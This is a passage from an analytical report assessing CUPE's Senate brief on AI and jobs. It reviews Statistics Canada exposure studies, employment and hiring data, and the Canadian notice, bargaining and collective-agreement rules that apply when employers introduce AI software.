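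Even this comparison could mislead if the university introduced the software in the courses where it most needed to save money, because those courses might have lost more hours anyway. As with the hospital jobs, a document linking the cut to the software would be more direct evidence. For student-services staff, counts of enquiries per student before and after the university introduced a chatbot would also help.

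## What Canadian statistics show about AI and employment

Canadian businesses are adopting AI quickly, but national statistics show no large-scale job losses so far. The clearest warning sign is that unemployed people from the occupations most exposed to AI are finding it harder to get work. These statistics can't establish whether CUPE's members have lost jobs to AI, because the occupations in the brief are small enough to shrink a great deal without noticeably changing the national figures.

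### AI use by businesses and workers

CUPE told senators that over 12% of private businesses were using AI in mid-2025, double the rate of a year earlier. The figure matches its source, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025). In the 2026 edition, 19.2% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% in the 2025 survey and 6.1% in 2024.

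Of the businesses that used AI, 20.6% used it for speech or voice recognition, the technology behind automatic captions and dictation software. That works out to about 4% of all businesses, up from about 2.4% in 2025. Use of AI was highest in information and cultural industries, at 42.3%. Businesses with 100 or more employees were only somewhat more likely to use AI (27.8%) than those with one to four (19.9%).

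Workers report more AI use than businesses do. In March 2026, 35.9% of workers aged 15 to 69 said they had used generative AI in their work in the past year, according to *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026). The rate was 53% in educational services and 16.3% in accommodation and food services. These figures come from questions that Statistics Canada added to its Labour Force Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official employment figures. The worker and business surveys measure different things, since a worker may use a chatbot that the employer never bought, and the business survey counts each business once, however many people it employs.

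CUPE also pointed out that Statistics Canada was not collecting data on AI use in the public sector, where most of its members work. CUPE relied instead on a report by the accounting and consulting firm MNP, which found that 23% of municipalities were using AI and more than half were exploring or planning its use. The new questions for workers partly fill this gap, because many people in educational services work for public schools and universities. Statistics Canada published the answers in July, after CUPE sent its brief. The answers still can't show which hospitals have bought dispatch software or what happened to the dispatchers.

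### What employers say about their staff

In the 2026 business survey, 44.4% of businesses using AI said they had changed their training or staffing practices because of it. This figure includes training and hiring, so it does not measure job cuts. Training was the most common change, with 32.0% having trained existing employees and 21.6% having trained executives. Among AI users with at least 100 employees, 32.8% had hired people with AI skills.

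*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that about 6% of businesses using AI had reduced employment because of it. The share was about the same in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 surveys. This is consistent with Rosalie Wyonch's statement to the Human Rights Committee that 89.4% of firms using AI reported no related change in employment. If both figures describe the same group of firms, roughly 5% presumably added staff.

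The share of AI-using businesses that cut jobs because of AI stayed at 6%, but the number of businesses using AI doubled between the two surveys. Among all businesses, the share that cut jobs because of AI therefore rose from about four in 1,000 to about seven in 1,000. If the 6% rate held, the 2026 level of AI use would bring that share to nearly 12 in 1,000.

These percentages count businesses, not jobs. If six of 100 firms using AI reduced employment, they might have cut six jobs in total or 6,000. Mehdi and Frenette state that the number of workers displaced is unknown. The figures also leave out indirect effects, such as layoffs at a captioning company whose client switched to software.

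### How the exposure study works

Two of CUPE's national figures, 31% and 29%, come from *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (Mehdi and Morissette, 2024), a study published by Statistics Canada. Mehdi and Morissette scored occupations on AI exposure, which is how far the work overlaps with what AI can do, and on complementarity, which is how likely AI is to assist workers instead of replacing them. They did not count or forecast job losses.

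The exposure score starts with 52 human abilities, such as memorization, oral comprehension and finger dexterity, and ten uses of AI, such as speech recognition and translation. People recruited through an online crowdsourcing service rated how closely each use of AI is related to each ability. Adding the ten ratings gives the ability's own exposure, A. An occupation's score is a weighted average across the abilities:

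exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Both come from O*NET, an American database of occupations.

Suppose there were only two abilities, understanding speech (A = 7) and stamina (A = 4). For a typist, understanding speech scores 5 for prevalence and 4 for importance, which multiply to a weight of 20. Stamina scores 2 on both, for a weight of 4. The typist's exposure is (7 × 20 + 4 × 4) ÷ 24, or 6.5. A kitchen worker with the two weights reversed would score 4.5. The median for real occupations is about 6.0, so only the typist's job would count as highly exposed.

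Complementarity is the average of six scores out of 100, divided by 100. The scores cover communication, responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health, physical conditions, the seriousness and frequency of decisions, how far the work is from routine, and the preparation the job requires. A job with scores of 80, 80, 70, 80, 70 and 70 would have a complementarity of 0.75, above the median of about 0.6. A job with scores of 40, 40, 50, 60, 30 and 50 would have a complementarity of 0.45. The reasoning is that employers will want a person to make the final decision where mistakes have serious consequences, as in nursing.

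The two scores can also form a single index:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (complementarity − lowest complementarity of any occupation))

The researcher chooses the weight w, from 0 to 1. If a job has an exposure of 6.5 and its complementarity is 0.3 above the lowest, its adjusted score is 4.55 when w is 1 and about 5.5 when w is 0.5. CUPE's percentages don't depend on this choice, because Mehdi and Morissette obtained them by dividing occupations at the medians of exposure and complementarity. The table shows the groups, with figures for May 2021.

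| Group | Employees | Examples | CUPE's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, low complementarity | 4.2 million (31%) | Data entry clerks, accountants, programmers | Jobs "likely to dramatically change or disappear" |
| High exposure, high complementarity | 3.9 million (29%) | Family doctors, nurses, teachers | Workers will likely do their jobs alongside AI |
| Low exposure | 5.4 million (40%) | Carpenters, cashiers, firefighters | Not mentioned |

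Because the study divides occupations at the median, about half of them will count as highly exposed however good or bad AI is. If AI became twice as relevant to every ability, every exposure score and the median would double, and the same 31% of employees would be in the first group. The study is useful for comparing occupations, but the 31% is of little help in estimating how many jobs AI will change.

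### How CUPE described the findings

Mehdi and Morissette wrote that the tasks of people in the first group "could be replaceable by AI in the future". CUPE described the jobs themselves, not just their tasks, as "likely" to change dramatically or disappear, which is a stronger claim than "could". CUPE changed the finding about the 29% less, but left out the condition that workers need the skills to benefit from AI.

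The researchers had warned against this kind of reading. Their estimates rest mostly on whether automation is technically feasible, and an employer may have financial, legal or institutional reasons not to replace anyone. They wrote that exposure "does not necessarily imply a risk of job loss" and that, at the very least, it could mean some change in the job. For example, at least three-quarters of computer and information systems professionals are in the first group, yet their numbers grew by 39% between 2016 and 2021, faster than any of the other 27 broad occupations in the study.

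In CUPE's defence, "dramatically change or disappear" covers changed jobs as well as lost ones. The scores also reflect judgments about what AI could do several years ago, and Mehdi and Morissette expected them to become less applicable as AI improved. AI can do far more now, so some of the jobs in the second group may be easier to automate than the study suggests. That would justify a new estimate, but the study's estimate still isn't a forecast.

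The national figure also doesn't represent CUPE's members well. Only 23% of unionized employees were in the first group, compared with 35% of non-union employees, largely because many union members work in health care and education. CUPE could have given senators the 23% figure, which comes from the same study.

The study supports some of CUPE's four examples more than others. At least three-quarters of employees in administrative and office support occupations are in the first group, which probably includes transcriptionists and hospital dispatchers. Support occupations in sales and service, which probably include kitchen helpers, are among the least exposed to AI. Older forms of automation may threaten them more. An earlier study rated some jobs at high risk from automation in general, and 60% of the employees in those jobs were in the low-exposure group for AI.

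### Women's jobs

CUPE wrote that some research had found "twice as many women-dominated jobs at risk compared to men-dominated jobs", citing a 2023 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The ILO estimated that the share of women in jobs open to automation was more than double the share of men, which is a comparison of workers rather than occupations. The study was global, so its ratio may not hold for Canada.

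The difference in wording can matter. Suppose women hold 80% of clerical jobs. If AI replaced clerical work, the men in the other 20% would lose their jobs too, and a count of women-dominated jobs would include theirs.

Sarah Ryan gave the Human Rights Committee an apparently newer ILO estimate, which does compare occupations and puts the share of jobs at high risk more than five times as high in women-dominated ones. On that measure, the brief understated the gap when it said "twice". Both ILO estimates, like the Canadian ones, concern what AI could automate, not what employers have done.

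The gap between women and men is smaller in Canadian figures. Mehdi and Morissette found that 38% of women were in jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, compared with slightly over a fifth of men. Men are more likely to work in the skilled trades, which AI affects less. Women were also more likely to be in jobs that AI might assist (33%, compared with 25% of men). So CUPE was right that the risk falls more heavily on women, although a higher share of women may also benefit.

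### Employment since ChatGPT

Mehdi and Frenette tested whether employment had fallen in the exposed occupations. They used Labour Force Survey data from January 2015 to December 2025 to measure employment growth in the same three groups of occupations from November 2022, when ChatGPT became widely available. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, employment in the group with high exposure and low complementarity should have fallen behind.

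It didn't, and by December 2025 men's employment in that group was about 10% higher than in November 2022 and women's was about 5% higher. Neither the gap between men and women nor the differences from the other two groups were statistically significant, so they could be due to chance in who answered the survey.

The researchers also compared industries, accounting for earlier growth, firm size, unionization and the potential for remote work. Each additional percentage point of an industry's jobs in the most replaceable group was associated with 0.039% lower employment growth, which would be less than 0.8% for 20 additional points. Again, the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison left out public administration, education, and health care and social assistance, so it offers almost no evidence about the sectors where most CUPE members work.

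Other research reaches similar conclusions. TD Economics, the research arm of a large Canadian bank, used Statistics Canada's classification and found that workers in the most replaceable group had fared much better in Canada than in the United States since late 2022. It later forecast gradual change rather than widespread job losses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026). *Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain*, an analysis of Canadian job postings by the think tank The Dais, found no clear evidence yet that AI was eroding middle-income jobs. The Bank of Canada's *Productivity in the age of AI* (2026), a summary of a deputy governor's speech, also concludes that AI has not caused large-scale job losses.

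The results are reassuring about the economy as a whole, but they don't prove that AI had no effect. Employment in exposed occupations might have grown faster without AI. The period also included a recovery from the pandemic, a surge in immigration and a trade dispute with the United States. C.D. Howe Institute (2026) lists AI, trade and demographics among the forces that shaped the labour market in 2025, and their effects are hard to separate. The data also end in December 2025, and AI has improved and spread since then.

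### Fewer people finding work

Total employment changes slowly and can hide trouble among people looking for work, so the Bank of Canada's *Early signs of AI-driven adjustments in Canada’s labour market* (2026) examines movements into and out of jobs. It uses individual records from the Labour Force Survey and a different exposure index, which accounts for ethical and regulatory limits on using AI. For example, the index ranks judges among the least exposed workers because relying on AI alone for legal rulings would be unethical. Data entry clerks, receptionists and health information management workers are among the most exposed.

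The table gives the estimated difference between workers with 100% exposure and those with none, in percentage points.

| Measure | 2015–19 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of being unemployed | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Chance that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 | −13.9 |
| Chance that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The figure of −13.9 is larger than the gap any real worker faces, because no occupation is at either extreme of the exposure scale. For two occupations with exposure scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the gap in the chance of finding a job would be 0.4 times as large, or about 5.6 points in 2025, which is still a big increase from 0.9 points in the earlier period. But people in exposed occupations were hardly more likely than others to lose or leave a job.

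This is the pattern to expect if employers are cutting jobs through attrition, as in the example of the four retiring typists. It is also compatible with Mehdi and Frenette's results, since employment in an occupation can hold steady while newcomers struggle to enter it.

A competing explanation is that hiring has been weak almost everywhere. The Bank of Canada's *Canada's labour market* describes a "low hire–low fire" market, in which layoffs stayed low while unemployed people's chances of finding work fell close to their lowest point in 30 years. Job vacancies support this view. Mehdi and Frenette found that between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, vacancies fell by almost 50% both in the most replaceable occupations and in those with low exposure. AI is very unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in low-exposure jobs such as carpentry and cashier work.

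The general slump doesn't explain why the gap between workers exposed to AI and those who aren't widened, so AI may well account for part of the widening. But the central bank's figures compare 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so on their own they don't show whether the gap opened before or after ChatGPT's release. The economists call their results early signals and do not attribute the differences to AI alone.

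The average exposure score was 0.29, which the Bank of Canada economists took to suggest that close to a third of jobs may change substantially. McIntyre (2026) repeated the one-third figure in a press article, *AI may be making it harder for some Canadians to find jobs*. But the average alone can't show how many jobs face a substantial change, because a score of 0.29 could equally mean that AI affects 29% of the work in every job.

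### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment for young people comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for events affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same exposed occupations remained stable. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, which makes a general slump a less likely explanation.

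In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette found no significant difference in employment growth between exposed and unexposed occupations among employees aged 15 to 29. Employment in this age group grew by roughly 5% over the three years, while its population grew by 9%. Young people therefore fell behind, but apparently for reasons that affected all kinds of work.

Part of the contrast may come from the data. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up a quarter of the under-30 group and their employment fell by 16%, the whole group's employment would fall by 4%, which might be too small to distinguish from chance in a household survey. Mehdi and Frenette tried a narrower group, aged 15 to 24, but sampling error made the estimates for the three kinds of occupation too imprecise to be useful.

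Programming is the exception. Employment in coding-intensive jobs grew by almost 30% among people aged 30 to 49 and not at all among those under 30, and the difference has been statistically significant since late 2024. Coders aged 30 to 49 outnumbered those under 30 by two to one in November 2022 and by three to one in December 2025. Vacancies for coders with three years of experience or less fell by about 60%, compared with about 30% for more experienced coders. However, vacancies for less experienced workers also fell faster in other occupations, by about 45% compared with 20%. Technology companies had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so they may simply have needed fewer beginners afterwards.

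Economists still disagree about whether AI is reducing jobs for young workers. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said that AI may be reducing the number of entry-level jobs, according to Q107's *AI may be killing entry-level jobs, Bank of Canada governor warns*. *AI on the Horizon*, by the research organization Signal49, reports that employers adopting AI are more likely to reduce junior roles. By contrast, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a Statistics Canada study that reached that conclusion. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, found that the share of Canadians in their twenties working in well-paid occupations exposed to AI had slipped since 2022, but only after a sharp rise.

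Statistics Canada (2026) reported that youth employment fell by 64,000 in January and February 2026, after the main Canadian study ended in 2025, and that the unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 24 went back above 14%. These figures don't separate occupations exposed to AI from others, but they suggest that the study may already be out of date.

None of this evidence applies closely to the workers in CUPE's brief. For instance, most of the transcriptionists at The Ottawa Hospital had more than ten years of seniority, while the research on young workers is about people trying to start a career.

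### Why a survey would miss 500 transcription jobs

If hospitals across Canada eliminated 500 transcription jobs in one month because of AI, the Labour Force Survey would almost certainly not detect it. That would be several times the number of jobs lost in any case documented so far, and it would seriously harm a small occupation.

The survey interviews a sample of households, so its estimates vary by chance. Statistics Canada measures this variation with a standard error, which is roughly 30,000 jobs for the monthly change in national employment. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 60,000 jobs in either direction, so a loss of 500 jobs is less than a hundredth of the margin. If the survey reached one worker in 300, it would include, on average, fewer than two of the 500 people who lost jobs.

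Looking only at exposed occupations doesn't help much. The group with high exposure and low complementarity had 4.2 million employees in 2021, and 500 jobs are about 0.01% of that. Even if all of CUPE's roughly 6,100 communications members worked in that group and lost their jobs, its employment would fall by about 0.15%. Mehdi and Frenette could not distinguish growth of 5% from growth of 10% with any confidence.

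A narrower figure for transcriptionists would be better in principle, but it would rest on very few interviews. It would probably also include court reporters, since official statistics often combine the two occupations. Averaging several years of data would reduce the sampling error, but it would also blur the date of any change and make the change harder to connect to a particular system.

Some losses would not show up as lower employment, even in a perfect count. If NL Health Services moves a transcriptionist to another job, the survey might record the change of occupation but not the reason for it.

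The national data therefore can't confirm or refute CUPE's claim about its own members. Wyonch's statistic and Ryan's examples can both be right, although they seemed to Senator Wells to conflict. The data are much better evidence against the broader claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment in Canada by the end of 2025, but CUPE didn't make that claim in its brief.

### TechStat and the proposed observatory

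The 2025 federal budget gave Statistics Canada $25 million over six years, and $4.5 million a year, for the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Measurement Program (TechStat), which will cover businesses, individuals and employees. Starting in 2027, Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics on which AI technologies businesses use, how common they are, and their benefits and challenges.

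CUPE had been calling for a program like this. In its commentary *Budget 2025*, which otherwise criticizes the government's AI plans, the union conceded that "we don't have data to understand how AI is transforming workplaces". CUPE wants unions to help design the new surveys. Their help would be useful because a question about "reducing employment" is likely to miss unfilled vacancies and reassigned workers unless someone familiar with those practices writes it.

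TechStat could improve on the present figures by collecting data on how many positions each employer eliminated, in which occupations, and what happened to the people in them. It would help CUPE's members most if it included hospitals, care homes and other public employers, since statistics on businesses alone would do little to fill the gap in public-sector data. A sample survey would still have difficulty producing reliable figures for an occupation of a few hundred people.

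CUPE called TechStat "a good start" in its brief but also asked for a Canadian Observatory on AI and Work, which would bring together academics, unions, civil society and government. It wants the federal government to pay for quantitative and qualitative research. The brief doesn't include a budget for the observatory or explain what powers it would have to obtain information from employers.

The main advantage of an observatory would be case studies of individual workplaces, such as hospitals that had bought dictation software. Twenty such studies would provide more information about transcriptionists than another year of the Labour Force Survey. Cases supplied only by unions would mostly involve workplaces where something had gone wrong, while cases volunteered by employers would mostly be successes. It would be better to choose workplaces at random from a list of everyone who had bought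 a given system.

The Social Affairs Committee's interim report recommended that the government continue to measure AI's effects throughout the labour market, with particular attention to high-risk sectors and professions, and invest in research on the future of work. It did not recommend the observatory. The committee's final report is due before the first of TechStat's business statistics appear, so the committee will not be able to use them unless the Senate extends its study.

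## Notice and bargaining when AI changes work

A Canadian employer can usually buy AI software without telling its workers. Its duties begin when the software is likely to change or end their jobs, and those duties vary widely between workplaces. Federal law entitles a broadcaster's union to 120 days' notice of some changes and sometimes lets the union reopen its contract. Ontario's labour relations law gives a hospital union neither right, so its members depend almost entirely on their collective agreement.

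### What a broadcaster owes its captioners

Suppose a broadcaster signs a contract in January for an automatic captioning system. The broadcaster's collective agreement covers 400 people, including 30 captioners, and has two years left. Federal labour law doesn't require the broadcaster to tell the union about the purchase, or about a trial that doesn't change anyone's job.

Sections 51 to 55 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985) set the rules for technological change. An employer makes such a change when it introduces equipment or material of a different nature or kind from what it used before, and changes how it operates as a direct result. Installing the captioning system and taking captioners off live shows would probably meet this definition.

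If the change is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a "significant number" of employees under the agreement, the employer must give the union at least 120 days' written notice. The notice must describe the change and give its date, the approximate number and type of employees affected, and the likely effect on them. If the union asks, the employer must also provide a more detailed description, the names of the employees likely to be affected first, and its reasons for the change.

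If TVA gave its union a statement of reasons before automating its captions, that document could resolve much of the uncertainty about TVA's captioners, but CUPE's brief doesn't cite one.

If the broadcaster gives notice on 1 March, it can't make the change before 29 June. The union has 30 days from receiving the notice to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, the federal labour tribunal, for permission to reopen bargaining on working conditions and job security. The board can agree only if the change is likely to substantially harm a significant number of employees.

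Once the union applies, the broadcaster has to wait for the board's decision, even past 29 June. If the board refuses the union's request, the broadcaster can go ahead. If the board grants it, the broadcaster must first reach an agreement with the union or complete most of the steps the Code requires before a legal strike or lockout, which normally include conciliation and a 21-day waiting period. The union can't veto the software, but the delay gives it a chance to win retraining, guaranteed pay or better severance.

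If a broadcaster gives no notice, the board can suspend the change for up to 120 days, reinstate workers who lost their positions and order the employer to pay their lost wages. But the union must complain within 30 days of when it learned, or should have learned, that the employer had broken the rule, so a local that is slow to notice new software could miss the deadline.

An employer that lays off 50 or more people at one establishment within four weeks must also notify the federal Labour Program at least 16 weeks ahead, according to BCF's *Group Termination* (2025). Laying off the 30 captioners would not reach that threshold by itself. Laying off the roughly 50 captioners at TVA and SETTE would reach it only if nearly all of them worked for one of the two.

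Below the threshold, individual notice rises from two weeks to eight with length of service, according to Legal Matters Canada. Severance is two days' pay per year of service, so a captioner with ten years on the job would get eight weeks' notice and 20 days' severance pay.

### Gaps in the federal rules

The technological change sections apply only where there is a collective agreement. They also don't define a "significant number" of employees. The federal cabinet can define it by regulation, but otherwise the two sides can argue about whether 30 employees out of 400, or 7.5%, are enough. A broadcaster that automated one program at a time might affect only eight captioners each time, or 2%, and argue that it never owed the union notice.

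The phrase "of a different nature or kind" could also lead to disputes. TVA's captioners already repeated dialogue into a speech recognition system, so an employer in the same position could call a fully automatic system an upgrade of existing equipment. The union would have a good answer, because the new system works directly from the broadcast sound and removes the captioner's main task. A union would have a harder time winning the argument if a supplier added an AI feature to a program that staff had used for years.

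Attrition is another weak point. If five captioners retire and the broadcaster doesn't replace them, it can argue that it hasn't affected the remaining staff's job security. The remaining captioners might reply that their workload and prospects have changed, but a union would probably find this harder to prove than a layoff.

The Code also contains three exceptions to the notice and reopening rules. One applies if the employer told the union about the change in time for the last regular round of bargaining. For instance, if the previous agreement expired on 31 December and the broadcaster announced in November that it would automate captioning the next summer, the union could have dealt with the plan in its regular negotiations. This exception is reasonable because the union could bargain over the change with the usual right to strike.

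The rules also don't apply if an agreement has its own procedure for negotiating and finally settling these matters during its term, or if it helps workers adjust to technological change and states that the sections don't apply. The statute sets no minimum for that help, so a union could give up the right to reopen bargaining in return for fairly modest training provisions. A captioner therefore has to read the collective agreement to find out whether the federal rules apply.

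### Provincial rules

The federal sections don't cover hospitals or long-term-care homes, which fall under provincial law. British Columbia requires an employer to give the union 60 days' notice of any measure, policy, practice or change that will affect the employment terms or job security of a significant number of employees covered by a collective agreement. The employer and union must then try to develop an adjustment plan, which can include retraining and severance pay. Because the rule covers changes of any kind, an employer can't avoid it by arguing that its dispatch software isn't AI.

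Saskatchewan and Manitoba have technological change provisions closer to the federal ones and require 90 days' notice. Ontario's Labour Relations Act has no such provisions. Ontario requires notice of mass terminations, starting at eight weeks when an employer dismisses 50 or more people within four weeks, but few hospitals employ 50 transcriptionists or dispatchers.

Dilara Baysal, a researcher at Concordia University, wants governments to extend technological change protections beyond federally regulated workplaces. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Labour laws lagging behind AI disruption*, Baysal argues that the federal rules, which date from 1973, protect only about 6% of workers. That figure is correct. Baysal's conclusion that most other workers have no such protection is fair for Ontario, where CUPE has many of its hospital members, but it needs qualifying because the western provinces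 have their own protections.

Even in British Columbia, the BC Federation of Labour and other unions asked the province in 2024 to add language about AI to its labour laws (Phan Nay, 2026, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). The existing wording is probably broad enough to cover job losses. An explicit reference to AI would be more useful for software that monitors workers, since an employer may not think of monitoring as a change to the terms of employment.

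### What CUPE's Ontario hospital agreement adds

The Ontario Council of Hospital Unions (OCHU), a CUPE body, negotiates a central agreement for CUPE's hospital locals in Ontario. CUPE's *Members guide to OCHU central collective agreement* (2023) explains how arbitrators have interpreted it. The agreement protects workers better than the Canada Labour Code does in several respects.

Suppose a hospital buys dictation software and plans to eliminate four transcription positions. Under the technological change article, the hospital must notify the union of any advances it has decided to introduce that will significantly change employees' status, discuss the change, and consider practical ways to reduce the harm. Employees who need new skills get up to six months of paid training. But the hospital can decide before consulting anyone, and the article sets no minimum notice period.

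The rules on layoffs are stronger. The hospital must give the union five months' notice and, within two weeks of giving it, set up a redeployment committee with equal numbers from each side. The committee looks for vacancies, identifies training needs and considers whether the hospital could bring contracted-out work back in-house. If a worker could do a vacant job after up to six months' retraining, the hospital must give that worker the job.

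A committee needs good information to propose realistic alternatives. In a 2017 case, a hospital gave the union a summary it had written of a contract with an outside company, and the arbitrator ruled that the union was entitled to the full contract. A local could use the same right to ask for a software contract and check whether the supplier had promised savings on staff.

These duties apply to attrition as well. When a position becomes vacant, the hospital has 30 days to advertise the position or notify the union that it intends to eliminate it. A redeployment committee must meet even if nobody is losing a job, and arbitrators can award damages if the hospital fails to set one up. In the earlier example of a hospital that doesn't replace four retiring typists, the union would have a notice for each position. If hospitals followed this rule, CUPE should be able to count the positions they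 eliminated without layoffs.

Before sending layoff notices, the hospital must offer early retirement and then, if it still needs to cut jobs, voluntary exit packages. Each package is worth two weeks' pay per year of service, up to 52 weeks. A transcriptionist with 20 years' service who accepted one would receive 40 weeks' pay. If she waited for a layoff notice and then resigned within 30 days, she would receive at most 16 weeks' pay, plus up to $3,000 for tuition. A worker who stays can take the job of a colleague with less seniority, which is called bumping.

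A hospital can avoid the layoff process by reassigning people, but only to suitable permanent positions at the same or a nearby site, on similar shifts, and with no cut in pay or hours. Arbitrators enforce these conditions strictly, and in one case ruled that a loss of half an hour over two weeks violated them. The transcriptionist in Newfoundland and Labrador who faced a 90 km drive to her new workplace would have had a strong objection under these terms, although her own union's contract ruled out layoffs.

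The agreement's strongest protection may be its limit on contracting out. A hospital can't contract out its employees' work if that causes layoffs, unless the contractor hires the displaced workers on the same terms. The usual remedy for breaking this rule is to cancel the arrangement and return the work.

CUPE used the rule against Perth and Smiths Falls District Hospital in eastern Ontario. The hospital had laid off its medical transcriptionists and given the work to Nuance, whose own transcriptionists used its eScription software. In May 2020 an arbitrator found that the software might well be a technological change, but that this did not allow the hospital to give the work to another company's employees.

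The case also strengthens CUPE's general claim that its members have lost transcription work. It is much more recent than the layoffs at The Ottawa Hospital, and it involves CUPE members and new transcription software. It is weaker evidence that AI alone was the cause, because the hospital replaced the transcriptionists with other people as well as software. CUPE's guide also doesn't say how many lost their jobs.

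A 1997 arbitration award concerned Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital that had hired a contractor to prepare and cook food and laid off its own food services staff. The arbitrator treated the "work" as the finished result, prepared food, so it didn't matter that the contractor used different technology and divided the tasks differently. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that sent its cooking to an outside centralized kitchen. Workers in a long-term-care home would need a similar clause in their own agreement.

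Both awards depended on a contractor's employees taking over the work. If doctors dictate into software that the hospital runs itself, there is no outside transcriptionist to compare with the one who left. The ban on contracting out therefore protects transcriptionists least when software replaces them completely. The union can insist on notice, discussion and retraining, but would find it much harder to get the work back.

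The table compares the minimum federal rules with CUPE's hospital agreement. A broadcaster's own collective agreement might add to the duties in the second column or replace some of them.

| Step | Broadcaster under federal law | Ontario hospital under CUPE's central agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to introduce software that will change jobs | 120 days' notice if it is likely to affect a significant number of employees | Notice and discussion if it will significantly change employees' status, with no fixed period |
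| Union wants new protections | May ask the federal board to reopen bargaining | Must usually wait for the next round of bargaining |
| Leaves a position vacant | Probably no duty | Must advertise it or give notice of its elimination |
| Lays off a few workers | Two to eight weeks' notice for most, plus severance | Five months' notice, a redeployment committee and exit offers |
| Moves the work to a contractor | No ban in the technological change rules | Not allowed if it causes layoffs, with a narrow exception |

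Other health-care agreements are less detailed. An Alberta agreement published by HSAA, a union of health professionals, requires the employer to give as much advance notice as possible of technology that will displace employees and to discuss reasonable ways to protect them. The technological change article in CUPE's Ontario agreement is similar. The study *Technological changes in the era of digitalization* examined more than 500 Canadian agreements covering office workers in health care and manufacturing, signed between 2000 and 2020, and found a wide range of approaches. Transcriptionists who lose their work to the same product may therefore have very different rights, depending on their agreement.

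### CUPE's bargaining guide

CUPE tells locals in its 2025 guide, *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, that "there is no single 'AI clause'". It advises them to find out what technology their employer uses, review the whole collective agreement, and improve it over several rounds of bargaining.

The guide begins with nine questions to help members spot AI. One is whether they have had to repeatedly proofread a text that changes slightly each time, which could mean they are training an AI system. Transcriptionists who correct drafts made by software might recognize this. Other questions are much less specific, such as whether a work vehicle has GPS tracking. A "yes" shows only that a local should investigate further.

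Several of CUPE's recommendations would close gaps in the existing rules:

| Problem | What CUPE tells locals to seek |
|---|---|
| The employer calls the new system an upgrade | A definition of technological change that includes updates and new uses of existing systems |
| The union doesn't know what software the employer has | A yearly list of digital technology and the personal data it collects |
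| Consultation leads nowhere | Deadlines for meetings, and the right to take disputes to arbitration |
| A worker moves to a lower-paid job | No loss of earnings, and continued employment in a position under the agreement |
| The employer relies on attrition | A minimum number of full-time permanent employees |

The last item matters because a ban on layoffs alone would not stop a department from shrinking as people retired. A minimum staffing level would prevent that, but it would be one of the hardest demands to win. An employer would have to keep the same number of people even if it had fewer reports to type or residents to feed, whether or not it used AI.

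CUPE also wants a joint technology committee, as well as assessments of new systems before the employer introduces them and every year afterwards. The strongest remedy it suggests for job losses is a guarantee that no employee will be laid off. The alternatives include retraining, redeployment, longer notice and employer-paid benefits during a layoff.

The union's approach to contracting out is less certain to work. CUPE warns that an employer could contract out a whole job classification to an AI-based system, and suggests a clause that prohibits contracting out to "any other plant, person, company, or non-unit employee". The clause might cover an online captioning service, because another company provides it. Software on the employer's own computers is harder to cover, since it isn't a person or a company. A local that wanted to cover both would be safer naming software in the clause.

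CUPE's general point about the AI clause is persuasive, because the transcriptionists in the Perth and Smiths Falls case won through an article on contracting out that didn't need to mention AI. A local that gave up its contracting-out protection to get a new clause about algorithms could leave its members worse off.

### Contracts that mention AI

Some unions have won contract language that mentions AI. The strongest example comes from the film industry, where Local 891 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees represents about 10,000 theatre and film workers in British Columbia and Yukon. According to Phan Nay, its agreement defines machine learning and generative AI and requires employers to consult the union before using an AI tool. It also protects workers from liability if, for example, a tool they were told to use violates copyright.

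This agreement took effect in 2025, but some of its wording comes from contracts that other locals of the same union signed in 2023. Crystal Braunwarth, the local's business representative, says the language still works but needs updating. A right to consultation may not prevent job losses, but the union will at least know about a tool before members have to use it.

A more recent agreement at the University of Toronto has much weaker language on AI. The university had announced it would save $20 million in the next year's budget by not replacing employees who left. More than 6,100 staff, represented by United Steelworkers Local 1998, came close to striking over job security in the fall of 2026. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that their new contract includes a letter of intent on AI.

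The letter recognizes a need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training, and monitor how AI affects administrative work, but it does not prevent the university from replacing staff with AI. The contract's other job protections may matter more to an employee whose position is at risk, which fits CUPE's advice to look at the whole agreement. Still, monitoring could give the union evidence for the next round of bargaining, particularly if the university records which vacancies it leaves unfilled after introducing software.

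CUPE 3903, which represents teaching assistants, contract faculty and graduate research assistants at York University in Toronto, is currently trying to negotiate its own contract language on AI. Alam (2026), in *CUPE 3903 advances bargaining stage*, reports that the local's proposals cover AI tools such as the university's YU Aura. The two sides had met for almost 120 hours since July without reaching a deal, and were due to meet with a provincial conciliator on 13 November.

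CUPE has asked locals to tell the national office about any contract language on AI they win so that others can build on it. CUPE does not yet seem to have a well-known model contract of its own like Local 891's.

### The August 2026 hospital award

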